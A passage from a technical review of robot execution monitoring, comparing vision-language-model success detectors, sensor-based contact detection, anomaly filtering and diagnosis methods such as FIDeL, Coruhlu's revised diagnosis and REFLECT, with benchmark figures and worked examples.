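Google released a successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, in July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it judges success from raw video instead of still images, so it can catch spills and slips along the way, and that it achieved the highest accuracy in Google's own comparison. It found the moment of a critical event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. It was much less accurate at estimating how far a task had progressed, choosing the correct level out of five in 57.4% of cases. None of the three studies in the table includes ER 2, so they can't show whether it would also lead in other laboratories' tests.

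### The lean towards success, and its exceptions

Navasardyan and colleagues noticed the lean towards success in Gemma 4's written reasoning. They followed no fixed procedure, looked at only a small share of the errors, and warn that this part of their work has no statistical support. Their observations are still useful for understanding how a verdict goes wrong.

Gemma's reasoning often includes the doubtful detail, but the verdict is still "success". In one case, a toy lies at the opening of a drawer. The reasoning includes the question of whether the toy is in the drawer or just at the opening, but no answer. In another case, Gemma labels a failed stacking attempt a success on the grounds that there is no reason to believe it failed.

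Some of the reasoning describes things that aren't in the images. About 63 seconds into one kitchen recording, the robot drops an apple while carrying it to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. The step in Gemma's reasoning that is supposed to verify the result includes the claim that the apple is clearly visible inside the bowl.

The team found that Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for correct ones. Gemma's mistakes therefore weren't simply due to writing too little about difficult recordings, but the longer reasoning didn't necessarily cause them, since a difficult recording could lead to both. Guru and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length more directly by changing how much the Gemini models could reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right outcome in 51% of cases at the lowest setting and 48% at the highest, while Gemini Robotics-ER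 1.6 stayed at about 51% to 52%.

Their results also show that not every model leans towards success. The two models received the same images and the same prompt:

| Model | Failures recognised | Successes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 403 of 519 (78%) | 77 of 92 (84%) |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 510 of 519 (98%) | 12 of 92 (13%) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 74 of 159 failed grasps as successes. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 misclassified only eight of them, but it classified 62 of the 92 successful attempts as failed grasps, possibly because the simulator ended each run as soon as the robot had lifted the object, so the images may have shown little of the finished result.

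*OSCAR* (2026) reports another exception, in which a VLM judged 50 successful and 50 failed attempts by real robots and recognised 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes. The prompt allowed a "success" only if the robot had completed the task fully as described, which may have made the model stricter. RoboJev also tends to underestimate the probability of success on unfamiliar robots. Its estimates differed from the actual success rate by an average of 3 percentage points on the familiar robot and 15 on unfamiliar ones. A probability threshold chosen on one robot may therefore be wrong for another.

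### What 77% means for a robot that usually succeeds

FailBench has roughly equal numbers of failures and successes. A robot in regular use should fail much less often, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose 5% of its attempts fail, and its detector recognises 77% of failures and 77% of successes. Out of 1,000 attempts:

- 50 fail, and the detector recognises about 39 of them.
- 950 succeed, and the detector raises a false alarm for about 219 of them.

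Only 39 of the 258 alarms (about 15%) are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to recognise about 96% of successes while still catching 77% of failures.

The way a detector leans can change this result considerably, even when balanced accuracy stays at 0.77:

| Failures recognised | Successes recognised | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
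| 60% | 94% | 30 | 57 | 34% |
| 77% | 77% | 39 | 219 | 15% |
| 94% | 60% | 47 | 380 | 11% |

A tendency to judge attempts successful is therefore not always a defect. An engineer may prefer the first row, even though the detector misses 20 of the 50 failures, if a false alarm makes the robot put down a cup it had grasped properly and start again. The last row might be preferable, despite the 380 interruptions, when a missed failure could break something.

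The same detector can be more useful for filtering training data. In the middle row, it accepts about 743 attempts, of which 11 or 12 are failures. Filtering reduces the share of failures in the data from 5% to about 1.5%, but it also discards 23% of the good attempts. The remaining failures are the ones the detector can't recognise, so a policy trained on the filtered data may learn those mistakes in particular.

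### Errors that a written effect could prevent

Some errors come from an unclear standard of success. "Put the toy in the drawer" doesn't specify whether a toy in the mouth of the drawer counts. Gemma also judged a bolt to be inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. A written effect such as "the whole toy is behind the drawer front" would make the standard clear. Checking preconditions could also help. Gemma judged some attempts successful even though a bowl sat upside down throughout the recording, and asking separately whether the bowl was upright might have revealed the error.

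The labels in FailBench follow different standards too. In one source, an attempt counts as a failure if any moment of it is abnormal, even if the robot recovers and finishes the job. In another, 61 of the 67 failures are timeouts. A model that looks only at the final result could lose points on such recordings without misreading any images. Telling it the standard might raise its score without improving its vision, but the size of this effect can't be measured from FailBench's single question about success.

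*SPECOLA* (2026) evaluates robots against written specifications, measuring each condition separately. In a task that involves stacking three bowls, the centres of neighbouring bowls must be within 4 cm of each other horizontally and at least 5 mm apart vertically. The lowest bowl must tilt by less than 7 degrees, and both arms must return close to where they started. The policy π0.5 failed in six of 25 arrangements, and the benchmark's own scoring gave all six the same partial score. The separate measurements showed that two of the six had failed in opposite ways. Measurements this precise require the bowls' positions, which a camera image alone doesn't provide.

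A VLM can also judge an action directly against a written description of its expected effect. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), Qwen3.7-Plus receives the expected state of the world after each action, together with the camera images, and decides whether the action has succeeded, has failed or is still in progress. It was right in 93% of 90 test cases from three robots. This is encouraging, but there is no comparable result without the written description, so the score can't be attributed to the description. The robot also never recovered from the failures in the test, and such failures may be easier to see than near misses.

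Writing down the expected effect might not have helped with the apple, because Gemma's reasoning already included a check of whether the apple was in the bowl and reached the wrong answer. Careful wording also doesn't fully solve the problem of unclear standards, because models that score robot recordings can be sensitive to rewording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies this problem.

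### Contact that the camera barely shows

The lowest scores in FailBench come from a set of recordings in which people remotely control a robot arm to assemble and take apart small components. The 13 detectors averaged 0.52 on this set, and none exceeded 0.60 in the main comparison. With only 124 recordings, the best of 13 random guessers might score nearly as high as 0.60. A majority vote of the three best detectors scored 0.55. Each recording included two outside views and one from the robot's wrist, so a single badly placed camera can't fully explain the low scores.

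Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that detectors do well when the outcome depends on which object moved and badly when it depends on contact. In their reading of the errors, models usually caught a robot handling the wrong object but often missed a grasp that slipped or a gripper that closed on nothing. This fits the assembly scores, but the team did not label the attempts by type of failure, so they haven't measured the difference across the benchmark. The assembly tasks might also be hard because the models lack information about what the finished parts should look like. If so, a written description of the expected effect or a reference picture would help.

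Cropping a recording to the relevant area can make small details easier to judge. Gemini 3 Flash looked at four frames and the instruction, then drew a rectangle around the area that would decide the outcome. It then judged the recording again with the fixed camera views cropped to that rectangle. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

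Cropping raised the score by almost 11 points on one simulated source, where the decisive object was small in a wide picture, but lowered it by 4 to 5 points on two others. With Gemma, blacking out the surroundings worked nearly as well as cropping, while enlarging the cropped area made the result slightly worse. The benefit therefore seems to come more from removing distractions than from showing extra detail. On the assembly tasks, Gemini's score rose only from 0.57 to 0.59. Gemma's rose from 0.61 in the repeat run without cropping to at best 0.65 with the surroundings blacked out, a gain of about five recordings.

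Some fine details are visible but hard for a general model to interpret. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gripper only 1 mm out of place can cause a failure. The researchers showed models two images and asked which was closer to completing the task. On eight simulated kitchen tasks, Gemini 3 was right 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model with seven billion parameters, trained on the same policy's successes and failures, was right 94% of the time. On real recordings, the figures were 55% and 90%.

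So the images contained information that Gemini 3 wasn't using. But comparing two images is easier than judging one attempt on its own, and the model had been trained on examples of how this policy tends to fail. This kind of training could be worthwhile for a factory that repeats a few tasks with one policy. The result doesn't show that the model would recognise failures from another laboratory, which the specialists in FailBench handled poorly.

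### Adding touch, force and sound

If the camera can't show whether two parts are touching, a sensor in the gripper may be able to. *CoTacWAM* (2026), a manipulation system that combines vision and touch, detected contact correctly in 99.9% of samples with sensors on both finger pads, and in 92% with only a force sensor at the wrist. For judging the strength of the contact, the figures were 93% and 79%. These results are far better than the VLMs' results on assembly, but detecting that the gripper is touching something is much simpler than detecting that a peg is fully inserted.

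Even a perfect force reading needs interpretation, because when a robot pushes a plug into a socket, the force rises sharply whether the plug reaches the end of the socket or hits the panel beside the hole. *CoTacWAM* therefore feeds the recent history of force and motion into a small network, and it reports a failure only if the signs persist for a while. People have to label contact and motion events for each task to train this network, and its alarm threshold is also specific to the task.

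An explicit expectation could help with part of this task. If the plug has to travel 12 mm into the socket, for example, a sharp rise in force after 12 mm would confirm the effect, while the same rise after 2 mm would be a discrepancy. Somebody still has to supply that distance, much as Doyle and colleagues needed to know which sensor reading corresponded to which effect.

Many robots already record their own movements, which gives another source of evidence. In one FailBench recording, the grapes appear to be between the gripper's jaws in one camera's view, but two other cameras show them on the table. Gemma answered "success". The jaws had never closed, and a reading of the gripper's width would have shown this.

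When Dong and colleagues added raw gripper and arm readings to Gemini 3.1 Pro's prompt, its accuracy on the 100 long tasks barely changed, going from 67% to 68%. Their full system, ProTracer, uses sudden changes in these readings to choose which images the VLM sees, and a program turns the readings into plain descriptions of the movement. ProTracer reached 87% with the same VLM. The team did not test on the long tasks whether the choice of images or the descriptions mattered more.

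On the short recordings, removing the sensor readings lowered ProTracer's accuracy only from 99.3% to 98.2%, while removing the images lowered it to 90.3%, hardly better than answering "failure" every time. The readings helped much more with finding when the failure began. ProTracer placed that moment within half a second in 71% of failures with the readings and in 31% without them.

Sound could also reveal contact, such as a latch clicking, and the failure-explanation system REFLECT already uses it. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists text, images, video and audio as inputs to the model's streaming version, but not force or touch. To use force or touch readings, an engineer would have to convert them into text or pictures, or leave the decision to a separate detector like the one for the plug. Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings that the 13 detectors never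 received. Testing the detectors on the same attempts with and without these signals would show how many failures they missed because they relied on the camera alone.

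## Failures that nobody listed in advance

VLMs are appealing as monitors largely because they may detect problems that nobody thought of beforehand. Qi and colleagues argue that real failures are often too subtle and too varied to list, so a monitor should use a VLM's broad visual knowledge instead of a fixed set of categories. A knocked-over vase is a good test case, because someone programming a robot to move cups is unlikely to think about vases. But a classical monitor can sometimes detect the fallen vase too, and a VLM can fail to report it even when it is in plain view.

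### Everything else stays the same

Suppose a robot moves a cup from a table to a shelf. The action's effects make "cup on shelf" true and "cup on table" false. Under the STRIPS convention, every other statement stays as it was, so a monitor can treat any other change in a tracked predicate as a discrepancy, even if nobody foresaw the accident that caused it.

On the way to the shelf, the robot's arm tips over a vase of flowers:

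| | Vocabulary with "upright" | Vocabulary without "upright" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | cup on table, vase on table, vase upright | cup on table, vase on table |
| Predicted afterwards | cup on shelf, vase on table, vase upright | cup on shelf, vase on table |
| Observed afterwards | cup on shelf, vase on table | cup on shelf, vase on table |
| Discrepancy | "vase upright" is false | none |

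The monitor needs the larger vocabulary to detect the accident, even though no action description mentions vases. With the smaller one, the prediction matches the observation, since a vase lying on the table is still on the table. The smaller vocabulary would be enough to detect the vase rolling off the edge, but neither vocabulary covers the puddle.

The monitor also has to compare the whole predicted state with the whole observed state. Of the kinds of expectation that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe, only state expectations do this. A kernel leaves out the vase unless a later step needs it. DKPROMPT checks only the preconditions and effects of individual actions, so it would miss the vase even if its planning file had a predicate for "upright". The monitors that are best at ignoring a harmless plate on the counter are therefore bad at noticing a broken vase.

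Checking everything takes a lot of computation. With 20 objects, five properties and two relations between ordered pairs of objects, there are 5 × 20 + 2 × 20 × 19 = 860 statements to check. A VLM that got 1% of them wrong would report about nine false discrepancies after every action.

### Measuring harm instead of listing accidents

In a simulator, a program can track harm in general. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) do this in *OopsieVerse*, a set of 32 household tasks that separates completing a task from completing it safely. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with a health of 100. For mechanical damage, the program estimates the load on each part of an object from the contact forces, and at each moment subtracts

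damage = Λ × max(load − threshold, 0)

If a vase has a threshold of 40 and a Λ of 0.5, a load of 60 would reduce its health by 10 points, while a gentle tip onto a cushion might not reduce it at all. Similar formulas cover heat, cold and liquids, although only one of the two supported simulators can calculate those.

This covers many accidents that nobody described individually, but the vocabulary is still fixed. It can miss a failure that causes no damage, such as a robot dropping a house key behind the sofa.

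Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) use an even simpler measure in *Prism-GRPO*, a method for training policies. They record the largest force on any object other than the one the robot is supposed to handle, so the designer has to name only that target. Each attempt earns 1 point for success plus up to 0.2 points for avoiding contact with other objects, so any success scores higher than any failure. The policies needed up to 56% fewer attempts to reach a given success rate. They also learned faster when a VLM supplied the quality score, though this doesn't measure how many accidents the VLM detected.

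*RoboPRO* (2026), another benchmark for robot policies, also reports collisions separately from success. Both RoboPRO and OopsieVerse can show that a policy is careless because they use measurements from a simulator, but a robot in a real kitchen would need another way to detect what it had hit.

### What a question about success leaves out

A VLM has no fixed list of predicates, so when asked to describe the table after the move, it may well write that the vase has fallen over and water is running towards a laptop. But a success detector gets a question such as "Did the robot put the cup on the shelf?", and the correct answer is "yes" even if the vase fell. RoboJev couldn't mention the vase because it outputs only a probability. Navasardyan and colleagues also test only whether the task succeeded, so a detector could get a perfect score on FailBench without ever reporting a side effect.

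The claim that VLMs notice unlisted problems therefore needs to be split into three:

- **Naming:** a VLM can describe an unlisted problem when somebody asks it to look for one. There is good evidence for this.
- **Volunteering:** it mentions the problem when the question is about something else. In the most direct test so far, which did not involve robots, most models usually failed to do this.
- **Restraint:** it does not also report many problems that never happened. The evidence from robots is mostly unfavourable.

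### Asking a VLM to find fault

Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of naming unlisted failures in *Task Success is not Enough*. They collected 175 videos of 51 household tasks, mostly filmed with a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot gripper. In the bad videos, the task gets done but something undesirable happens in the process. In one, the gripper bumps a pot of eggs towards the edge of the table while moving a spatula. In another, a vegetable falls out of the pan during stir-frying. The good videos show the same tasks done properly.

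The researchers gave GPT-4V up to 30 images from each video and asked it to identify any undesirable, harmful or risky behaviour. The prompt included two sample answers, one with two problems and one with none, and a note that a video might contain no problems. They then compared the criticisms with a list of problems that people had written for each bad video, and also accepted valid criticisms that weren't on the list. They also tested Gemini 1.0 Pro, which could take only 16 images.

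| Measure | GPT-4V | GPT-4V with perfect fact-checking | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed problems found (recall) | 69% | 63% | 18% |
| Criticisms of bad videos that were valid (precision) | 62% | 98% | 45% |
| Bad videos that it criticized | 93% | 78% | 43% |
| Good videos that it passed | 6% | 98% | 72% |

GPT-4V found 69% of the problems, which was impressive for a model that had no list of them. But it also criticized 94% of the good videos, almost always for things that hadn't happened. Its balanced accuracy at detecting whether a video contained any problem was about 0.50, the same as guessing. It also reported false differences between equally good videos, rating a good video and its mirror image as equally good in only 4% of cases.

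Most of the false criticism came from misreading the images. Of 262 criticisms of bad videos, 116 included an event that the video didn't show. Less often, GPT-4V identified a real problem but gave the wrong cause, for example by connecting two unrelated events. Only two criticisms were of something harmless. One was that the robot had let go of scissors above the table, although a person was already holding them firmly.

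GPT-4V was therefore much better at judging what counts as bad behaviour than at recognising what happened in a video. In a separate test, GPT-4 read a written account of each bad video and identified the bad step in 110 of 114 cases. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this task was easier, because whoever wrote the account had already picked out the important events.

For the fact-checking column in the table, people told GPT-4V which events in its criticisms hadn't happened and let it revise its answer. This removed nearly all the false alarms, but GPT-4V also tended to delete partly correct criticisms instead of correcting them. The result is an upper limit on what fact-checking could achieve, since no robot has a perfect fact-checker. It also suggests a way to combine the two approaches: the VLM could propose a statement such as "the vase has fallen over", and a more reliable sensor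 or vision program could test it. The system would need a way to ground any statement the VLM proposed, which is the problem that made open vocabularies difficult for classical monitors.

These models are now nearly three years old, and newer ones read images much better. But later work has not solved the problem of deciding which criticisms to trust. *VISOR* (Saurabh and Ali, 2026) used versions of GPT and Gemini to judge the correctness and quality of robot behaviour in over 1,000 videos of four tasks. The models' uncertainty had little correlation with whether they were right, so an operator couldn't remove the false alarms by ignoring the judgments the models were unsure of.

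### Does failure training close the list again?

Qi and colleagues argue that several trained detectors, including AHA and the 2023 Flamingo success detector, assume a fixed set of failure modes. In their view, this reduces failure detection to classification and leaves out failures outside that set.

The objection applies fairly well to AHA, which explains failures in ordinary language but was trained on only seven kinds. Grislain and colleagues class six of these as control errors and only one, acting on the wrong object, as a mismatch with the instruction. The objection doesn't apply to Flamingo, whose human raters had no list of failure types.

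Even a detector that answers only "yes" or "no" can reject an attempt for a reason that nobody put in its training data, but it can't name the reason. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) give VLMs three possible labels for a moving robot's situation: safe, potentially unsafe and unsafe. These labels cover many kinds of hazard, but an operator who sees "unsafe" still has to find out what the hazard is.

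I-FailSense's high score on AHA's failures is weak evidence that a detector can recognize kinds of failure it was not trained on, because the test contained no successes. Pacaud and colleagues created a wider range of failures for Guardian, but that range is still limited to kinds listed in advance.

ARMOR's explanations are more open-ended than AHA's because people described the warehouse failures in their own words. But ARMOR's training data included failures with explanations from all four collections used in the evaluation, so the evaluation can't show how ARMOR would handle a kind of failure absent from its training.

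The explanation scores also give only limited evidence that special training helps. Another language model rated how closely each explanation of what had gone wrong matched the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one set of real warehouse videos, the specially trained ARMOR scored 0.50, and Claude 3.7, a general model given three worked examples, scored 0.41. On another set, they scored 0.70 and 0.69.

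### Seeing it and not mentioning it

The most direct test of volunteering comes from medicine. Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology cases for *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*. Each described a small growth in the lung, called a nodule, together with a separate, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When the instruction was to report all significant findings, the models mentioned the dangerous one nearly every time. When it was to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, the results were very different:

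| Model | Dangerous finding mentioned |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

When the instruction was to report only the nodule and nothing else, none of the four mentioned the danger in any case.

A model that omits a finding because of such an instruction is arguably just following it. Shin replies that people also miss things because a task narrows what they treat as relevant. The distinction hardly matters for a robot's monitor, since the vase goes unreported either way.

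The pattern also appeared with images. Shin added a star or a faint disc to chest pictures and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the four models reported it in 79% to 96% of cases. Two of the twelve original images weren't X-rays, but removing them didn't change the direction of any result.

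Three stronger models read 24 of the written cases. GPT-5 never mentioned the danger when asked about the nodule, although many of its answers were empty and only nine cases allowed a comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 96%, even when other findings were forbidden in the prompt and would supposedly be marked as errors. A robotics team therefore can't assume that a model will report a danger it wasn't asked about, because this varies by model. All three models now have successors, which may behave differently.

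Answer length also seems to matter. A single narrow question about the nodule led to the shortest answers and the most omissions. When asked more questions, the Claude models wrote longer answers and started to mention the danger again. Success detectors usually give very short answers, so if the same pattern holds for robots, they are the least likely to report a problem they weren't asked about.

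One remedy is to ask a separate open question. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each original case with GPT-4o mini's narrow report on it, and asked whether the report had left out anything critical. Claude found the omitted danger in all 24 cases. In 24 cases without a second danger, it raised three false alerts, none of which contained a made-up urgent finding.

That balance is much better than GPT-4V's on the household videos, but the second model read text, so it couldn't have GPT-4V's main problem of misreading images. When the models described chest images to which nothing had been added, GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of them. Even at the lower rate of one false alert in eight harmless cases, false alerts would far outnumber real ones on a robot whose actions rarely have serious side effects.

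### Flag every change, then ask what it means

A monitor can also look for unlisted problems without being asked. *Using Visual Anomaly Detection for Task Execution Monitoring* (2021) models successful runs because they vary only a little, which makes them easier to model than all the possible failures. The system learns the usual motions from videos of a robot putting a book on a shelf and treats other motions as anomalies. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) measures how far each camera image is from the most similar stored image. Both methods are statistical versions of the assumption that "everything else stays the same", with image features in place of predicates. They don't need a predicate such as "upright", but they may also react to a passer-by or a new tablecloth.

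Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) use a VLM to sort these alarms. Their system, FIDeL, which they present in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, works in four steps:

1. From at most a few dozen successful demonstrations, a program records how each patch of the camera image normally looks at each moment, and how much it varies.
2. During a run, the program finds the moment in the demonstrations that best matches the current image. It compares the two and produces a heat map of the differences.
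3. If enough patches exceed limits set from other successful demonstrations, the program flags an anomaly.
4. The VLM Qwen 2.5 receives a description of the task, a normal image, the current image and the heat map. It identifies the change and decides whether it is harmless or a failure.

In the vase example, the heat map would probably highlight the place where the vase fell, so the VLM would have to evaluate it even though nobody had mentioned vases. The researchers' examples of harmless changes include a person walking past in the background and screws lying on the work surface. Their examples of failures include a spilled cup and a dropped soldering iron.

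Rolland and colleagues tested the system on ten household and industrial tasks with a remotely controlled robot arm, and on soldering by a learned policy. On the soldering task, the share of non-failures that the unfiltered detector correctly passed fell by 23 percentage points when alarms about harmless changes were counted as false. Filtering the alarms with the VLM recovered much of this loss. The researchers report that the system with the filter recognised 85.8% of failures and correctly passed 74.8% of everything else. The filter also dismissed a few real failures that the detector had caught.

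This is the best evidence so far that a robot can catch unlisted failures without a specific question and still keep false alarms within limits. But the limits are loose, since the system raised an alarm for about a quarter of the observations without a failure. The percentages refer to individual observations during a run.

The VLM can't detect a failure that the first stage doesn't flag, and the first stage was mediocre on the ten varied tasks. A random abnormal image got a higher anomaly score than a random normal one about 71% of the time, compared with 87% for soldering. Some failures look normal in each individual image. If a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong order, FIDeL may miss the mistake, which is easy to detect with a written plan.

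It's also unclear whether FIDeL would report the vase. Rolland and colleagues define a failure as an anomaly that compromises the task, and the robot can still put the cup on the shelf with a vase lying on the table, so the VLM might reasonably classify the vase as harmless. A designer could add to the task description that the robot must not disturb anything else, but the VLM would then have to distinguish a vase that the robot knocked over from one that a person had moved.

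How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the robot does after each one. *RESCUE* (2026) tests this by restoring saved moments from 1,562 robot runs and comparing the results of different interventions. Some monitors that scored well on the usual measures of detection and timing did more harm than good once the downsides of false alarms and interventions were included. Accidents like the vase make it harder to balance detection against false alarms, because each kind is rare and a monitor has to watch many uneventful runs to catch one.

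## Explaining a failure and choosing what to do next

After an alarm, a robot can repeat the step, make a new plan or ask for help. PLANEX1 chose without working out why the step had failed. Choosing this way isn't enough if the gripper is too weak for the cup, or if the real mistake went unnoticed several steps earlier. In such cases the robot needs a diagnosis, a possible cause that explains its observations. Older systems infer the cause from a written model, while many newer ones have a language model write an explanation.

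### A refused book

*Intelligent Execution Monitoring in Dynamic Environments* (Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher, 2003) describes a wheeled robot that carries things between offices. Its low-level routines handle small problems, such as steering around a chair. If they can't solve a problem, they pass it to a reasoning program that has a logical model of the world and a history of the robot's actions.

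In this model, an action has normal and abnormal conditions. The normal conditions for delivering an item are that the robot is carrying it and is in the recipient's office, and the planner ensures in advance that both are met. The abnormal conditions include a recipient who can't be found and an item that has been lost. The planner assumes that none of these is true, so it doesn't have to check them before every delivery. The program drops these assumptions only when an action fails, and then searches for an abnormal condition that would explain the failure. Actions can also have abnormal effects. For example, a delivery may leave the recipient with the wrong item.

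In the paper's main example, Axel gives the robot book 1 for Steffen and book 2 for Sylvia. The robot can't sense what is in its tray.

1. Steffen takes a book, and the program records that he has book 1.
2. An obstacle blocks the door to Sylvia's office. The program records the door as unreachable and plans a detour through the corridor.
3. Sylvia refuses the book that the robot has brought.
4. The program finds two explanations in its history: book 2 got lost on the way, or Steffen took it by mistake. A ranking that the designers wrote in advance puts the mix-up first, because both books were in the tray when Steffen took one.
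5. The program changes its model so that Steffen has book 2 and the tray contains book 1. The planner then sends the robot back to swap them.

Steffen did have the wrong book. The mistake had happened during a delivery that seemed to succeed, so offering Sylvia the same book again would never have worked. The explanation helps with recovery because it corrects the stored state using the planner's predicates, so nobody has to write a special procedure for swapped books. Acting on the explanation also tests it. If Steffen had had the right book, the robot could have moved on to the theory that Sylvia's book was lost.

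Fichtner and colleagues acknowledge that such rankings involve a lot of speculation, and suggest using extra sensing to test the candidate explanations. A less likely explanation can be the better one to test first if it is quicker to check. Suppose the mix-up has a probability of 60% and takes six minutes to check, while a book lost in the corridor has a probability of 40% and takes two minutes. Checking for the mix-up first takes 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 minutes on average, while checking the corridor first takes 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.6 minutes.

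The team tried the system several times in their offices and report that it behaved as in the examples, but they don't give a success rate.

### Taking back a diagnosis

A robot may act on a diagnosis and find out later that it was wrong. Coruhlu (2021), in *Explainable Robotic Plan Execution Monitoring under Partial Observability*, describes a program that can replace an earlier diagnosis when new observations arrive. It assumes that only broken robot parts cause discrepancies, and looks for the smallest set X of broken parts, each with a time of breaking, such that

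simulate(initial state, actions so far, X) agrees with the observations.

If several sets are equally small, the program prefers parts that are known to break more often.

In the worked example, robot 1 has to bring a knife to a table and robot 2 has to bring a spoon. Each picks up its object from a shelf, moves to the table and puts the object down. The system can see only objects on the table. After three steps it sees the spoon but no knife, and three different faults would explain this:

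| Fault in robot 1 | Where the knife would be |
|---|---|
| The base broke before the move | In robot 1's hand, at the shelf |
| The left arm broke before the grasp | Still on the shelf |
| The left arm broke before the knife was put down | In robot 1's hand, at the table |

Bases break more often in this example, so the program settles on the base. It sends robot 2 to the shelf to take the knife from robot 1 and bring it to the table. Four steps later, there is still no knife on the table. Coruhlu compares three ways to continue:

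- **Augmented diagnosis** keeps the broken base and adds another fault. If that is robot 2's base, neither robot can move and no plan exists.
- **Reset diagnosis** uses only the latest observation. It finds a fault in robot 2 and treats robot 1 as healthy again. When robot 1 fails once more, the program returns to its first diagnosis, and it may go round in circles.
- **Revised diagnosis** looks for the smallest set of faults that fits all the observations. A single fault in robot 1's left arm is enough, so the program drops the broken base.

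The example seems to contain a mistake here. The user selects the version in which the arm broke before the grasp, and robot 2 repeats its trip to the shelf, this time successfully. But if the knife had been on the shelf all along, robot 2 should have succeeded the first time. Under the published rules, only the version in which robot 1 is standing at the table holding the knife seems to fit both observations. Readers can check this because the rules are written down, which is an advantage of diagnosis by inference.

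In simulated tests with two robots and ten objects, the program with revised diagnosis needed far fewer new plans:

| Broken parts | Measure | New plans without a diagnosis | New plans with a revised diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tasks completed | 80% | 92% |
| 2 | New plans per task | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | Tasks completed | 72% | 80% |
| 3 | New plans per task | 14.1 | 4.0 |

The version without a diagnosis even received the complete state of the world, while the version with one had to infer what it couldn't observe. Each row covers only 25 tasks, so the differences of two or three completed tasks could be due to chance. The drop in the number of new plans is much clearer. Without a diagnosis, a planner keeps making plans that use a broken arm.

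Revision mattered most when many parts were broken. With four robots, 20 objects and six broken parts, the program completed 4% of tasks using augmented diagnosis, 20% using reset diagnosis and 68% using revised diagnosis. The revised diagnoses matched only about 55% of the broken parts on average in these tests, so a diagnosis can be useful without being entirely right. If no plan can work around the faults, the program can find a small set of parts whose repair would make the goal reachable.

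The model assumes that every fault is a broken part, and these tests included no other kind. Coruhlu considers this assumption reasonable for places without people. In a family kitchen, a child might take the knife, and the program would then diagnose a broken arm or base and could stop using a working robot. The office robot has some protection against such mistakes because its designers can add an "inexplicable failure" to the end of the ranking, for cases where no listed cause fits.

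### REFLECT: from recording to explanation

A language model doesn't need a list of causes. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, used GPT-4 to explain failures from a written log of the robot's experience. GPT-4 couldn't look at the recording in this system, so other programs first had to turn the images, sound and robot data into text. They did so at three levels:

1. **Sensor data.** For each image, a program builds a scene graph, a network of objects, their states and their spatial relations. Geometric rules determine the relations. For example, one object is "inside" another if the two are less than 5 cm apart and over half of its measured points lie within the other's outline. An image model chooses each object's state from a fixed list, such as "open" or "closed". An audio model matches louder stretches of sound to labels such as "something drops".
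2. **Events.** The program keeps only the moments when the scene graph changes, a sound starts or stops, or a subgoal ends. It writes each of them as a line of text with a time.
3. **Subgoals.** A shorter log contains only the observations at the end of each subgoal, such as "put pot in sink".

GPT-4 then uses the short log to check whether each subgoal was satisfied. At the first subgoal it judges unsatisfied, the program gives GPT-4 the event log up to that time and prompts it to explain the failure. If GPT-4 judges every subgoal satisfied but the task failed, the program prompts it to explain what was wrong with the plan. In one such case, the robot had put a pot on the fourth burner and turned on the second. Finally, GPT-4 uses the explanation, the current state and the goal to write a correction, which in this case is to turn off the second burner and turn on the fourth.

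REFLECT therefore recreates much of a classical monitor. "Pot is inside robot gripper" is a predicate, and each subgoal supplies an expectation. But nobody has to list the exact effects of actions or the possible causes of failures, because GPT-4 infers from a subgoal such as "put pot in sink" what the log should contain.

To test the method, Liu and colleagues created RoboFail, with 100 failures in a simulated house and 30 by a real arm that a person controlled remotely in a toy kitchen. People compared each explanation with a reference and decided by majority vote whether it was correct. These are the results for simulated execution failures:

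| Version | Correct explanations | Correct time of failure | Successful corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.4% | 96.0% | 79.1% |
| Subgoal log only | 76.7% | 74.4% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4 summarises the sensor log itself | 55.8% | 67.4% | 65.1% |
| No subgoal check before the question about the cause | 46.5% | 62.8% | 60.5% |
| No explanation | – | – | 41.9% |

For planning failures, 84.2% of explanations were correct and 80.7% of corrections worked, compared with 56.1% without an explanation.

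The improvement from 41.9% to 79.1% is good evidence that an explanation can help a planner. In one case, the robot couldn't put a mug in a coffee machine because a cup was already there. GPT-4 planned to move the cup first when it was given the explanation, but repeated the original plan when it wasn't.

However, the version with the second-best explanations had the second-worst corrections. "The pot was not in the gripper" may be a correct explanation, but it leaves out what happened to the pot. The percentages imply 43 execution failures, so the gap in corrections between the second and third rows is only six cases and may be due to chance. Still, measuring the share of correct explanations can't replace testing whether the robot recovers.

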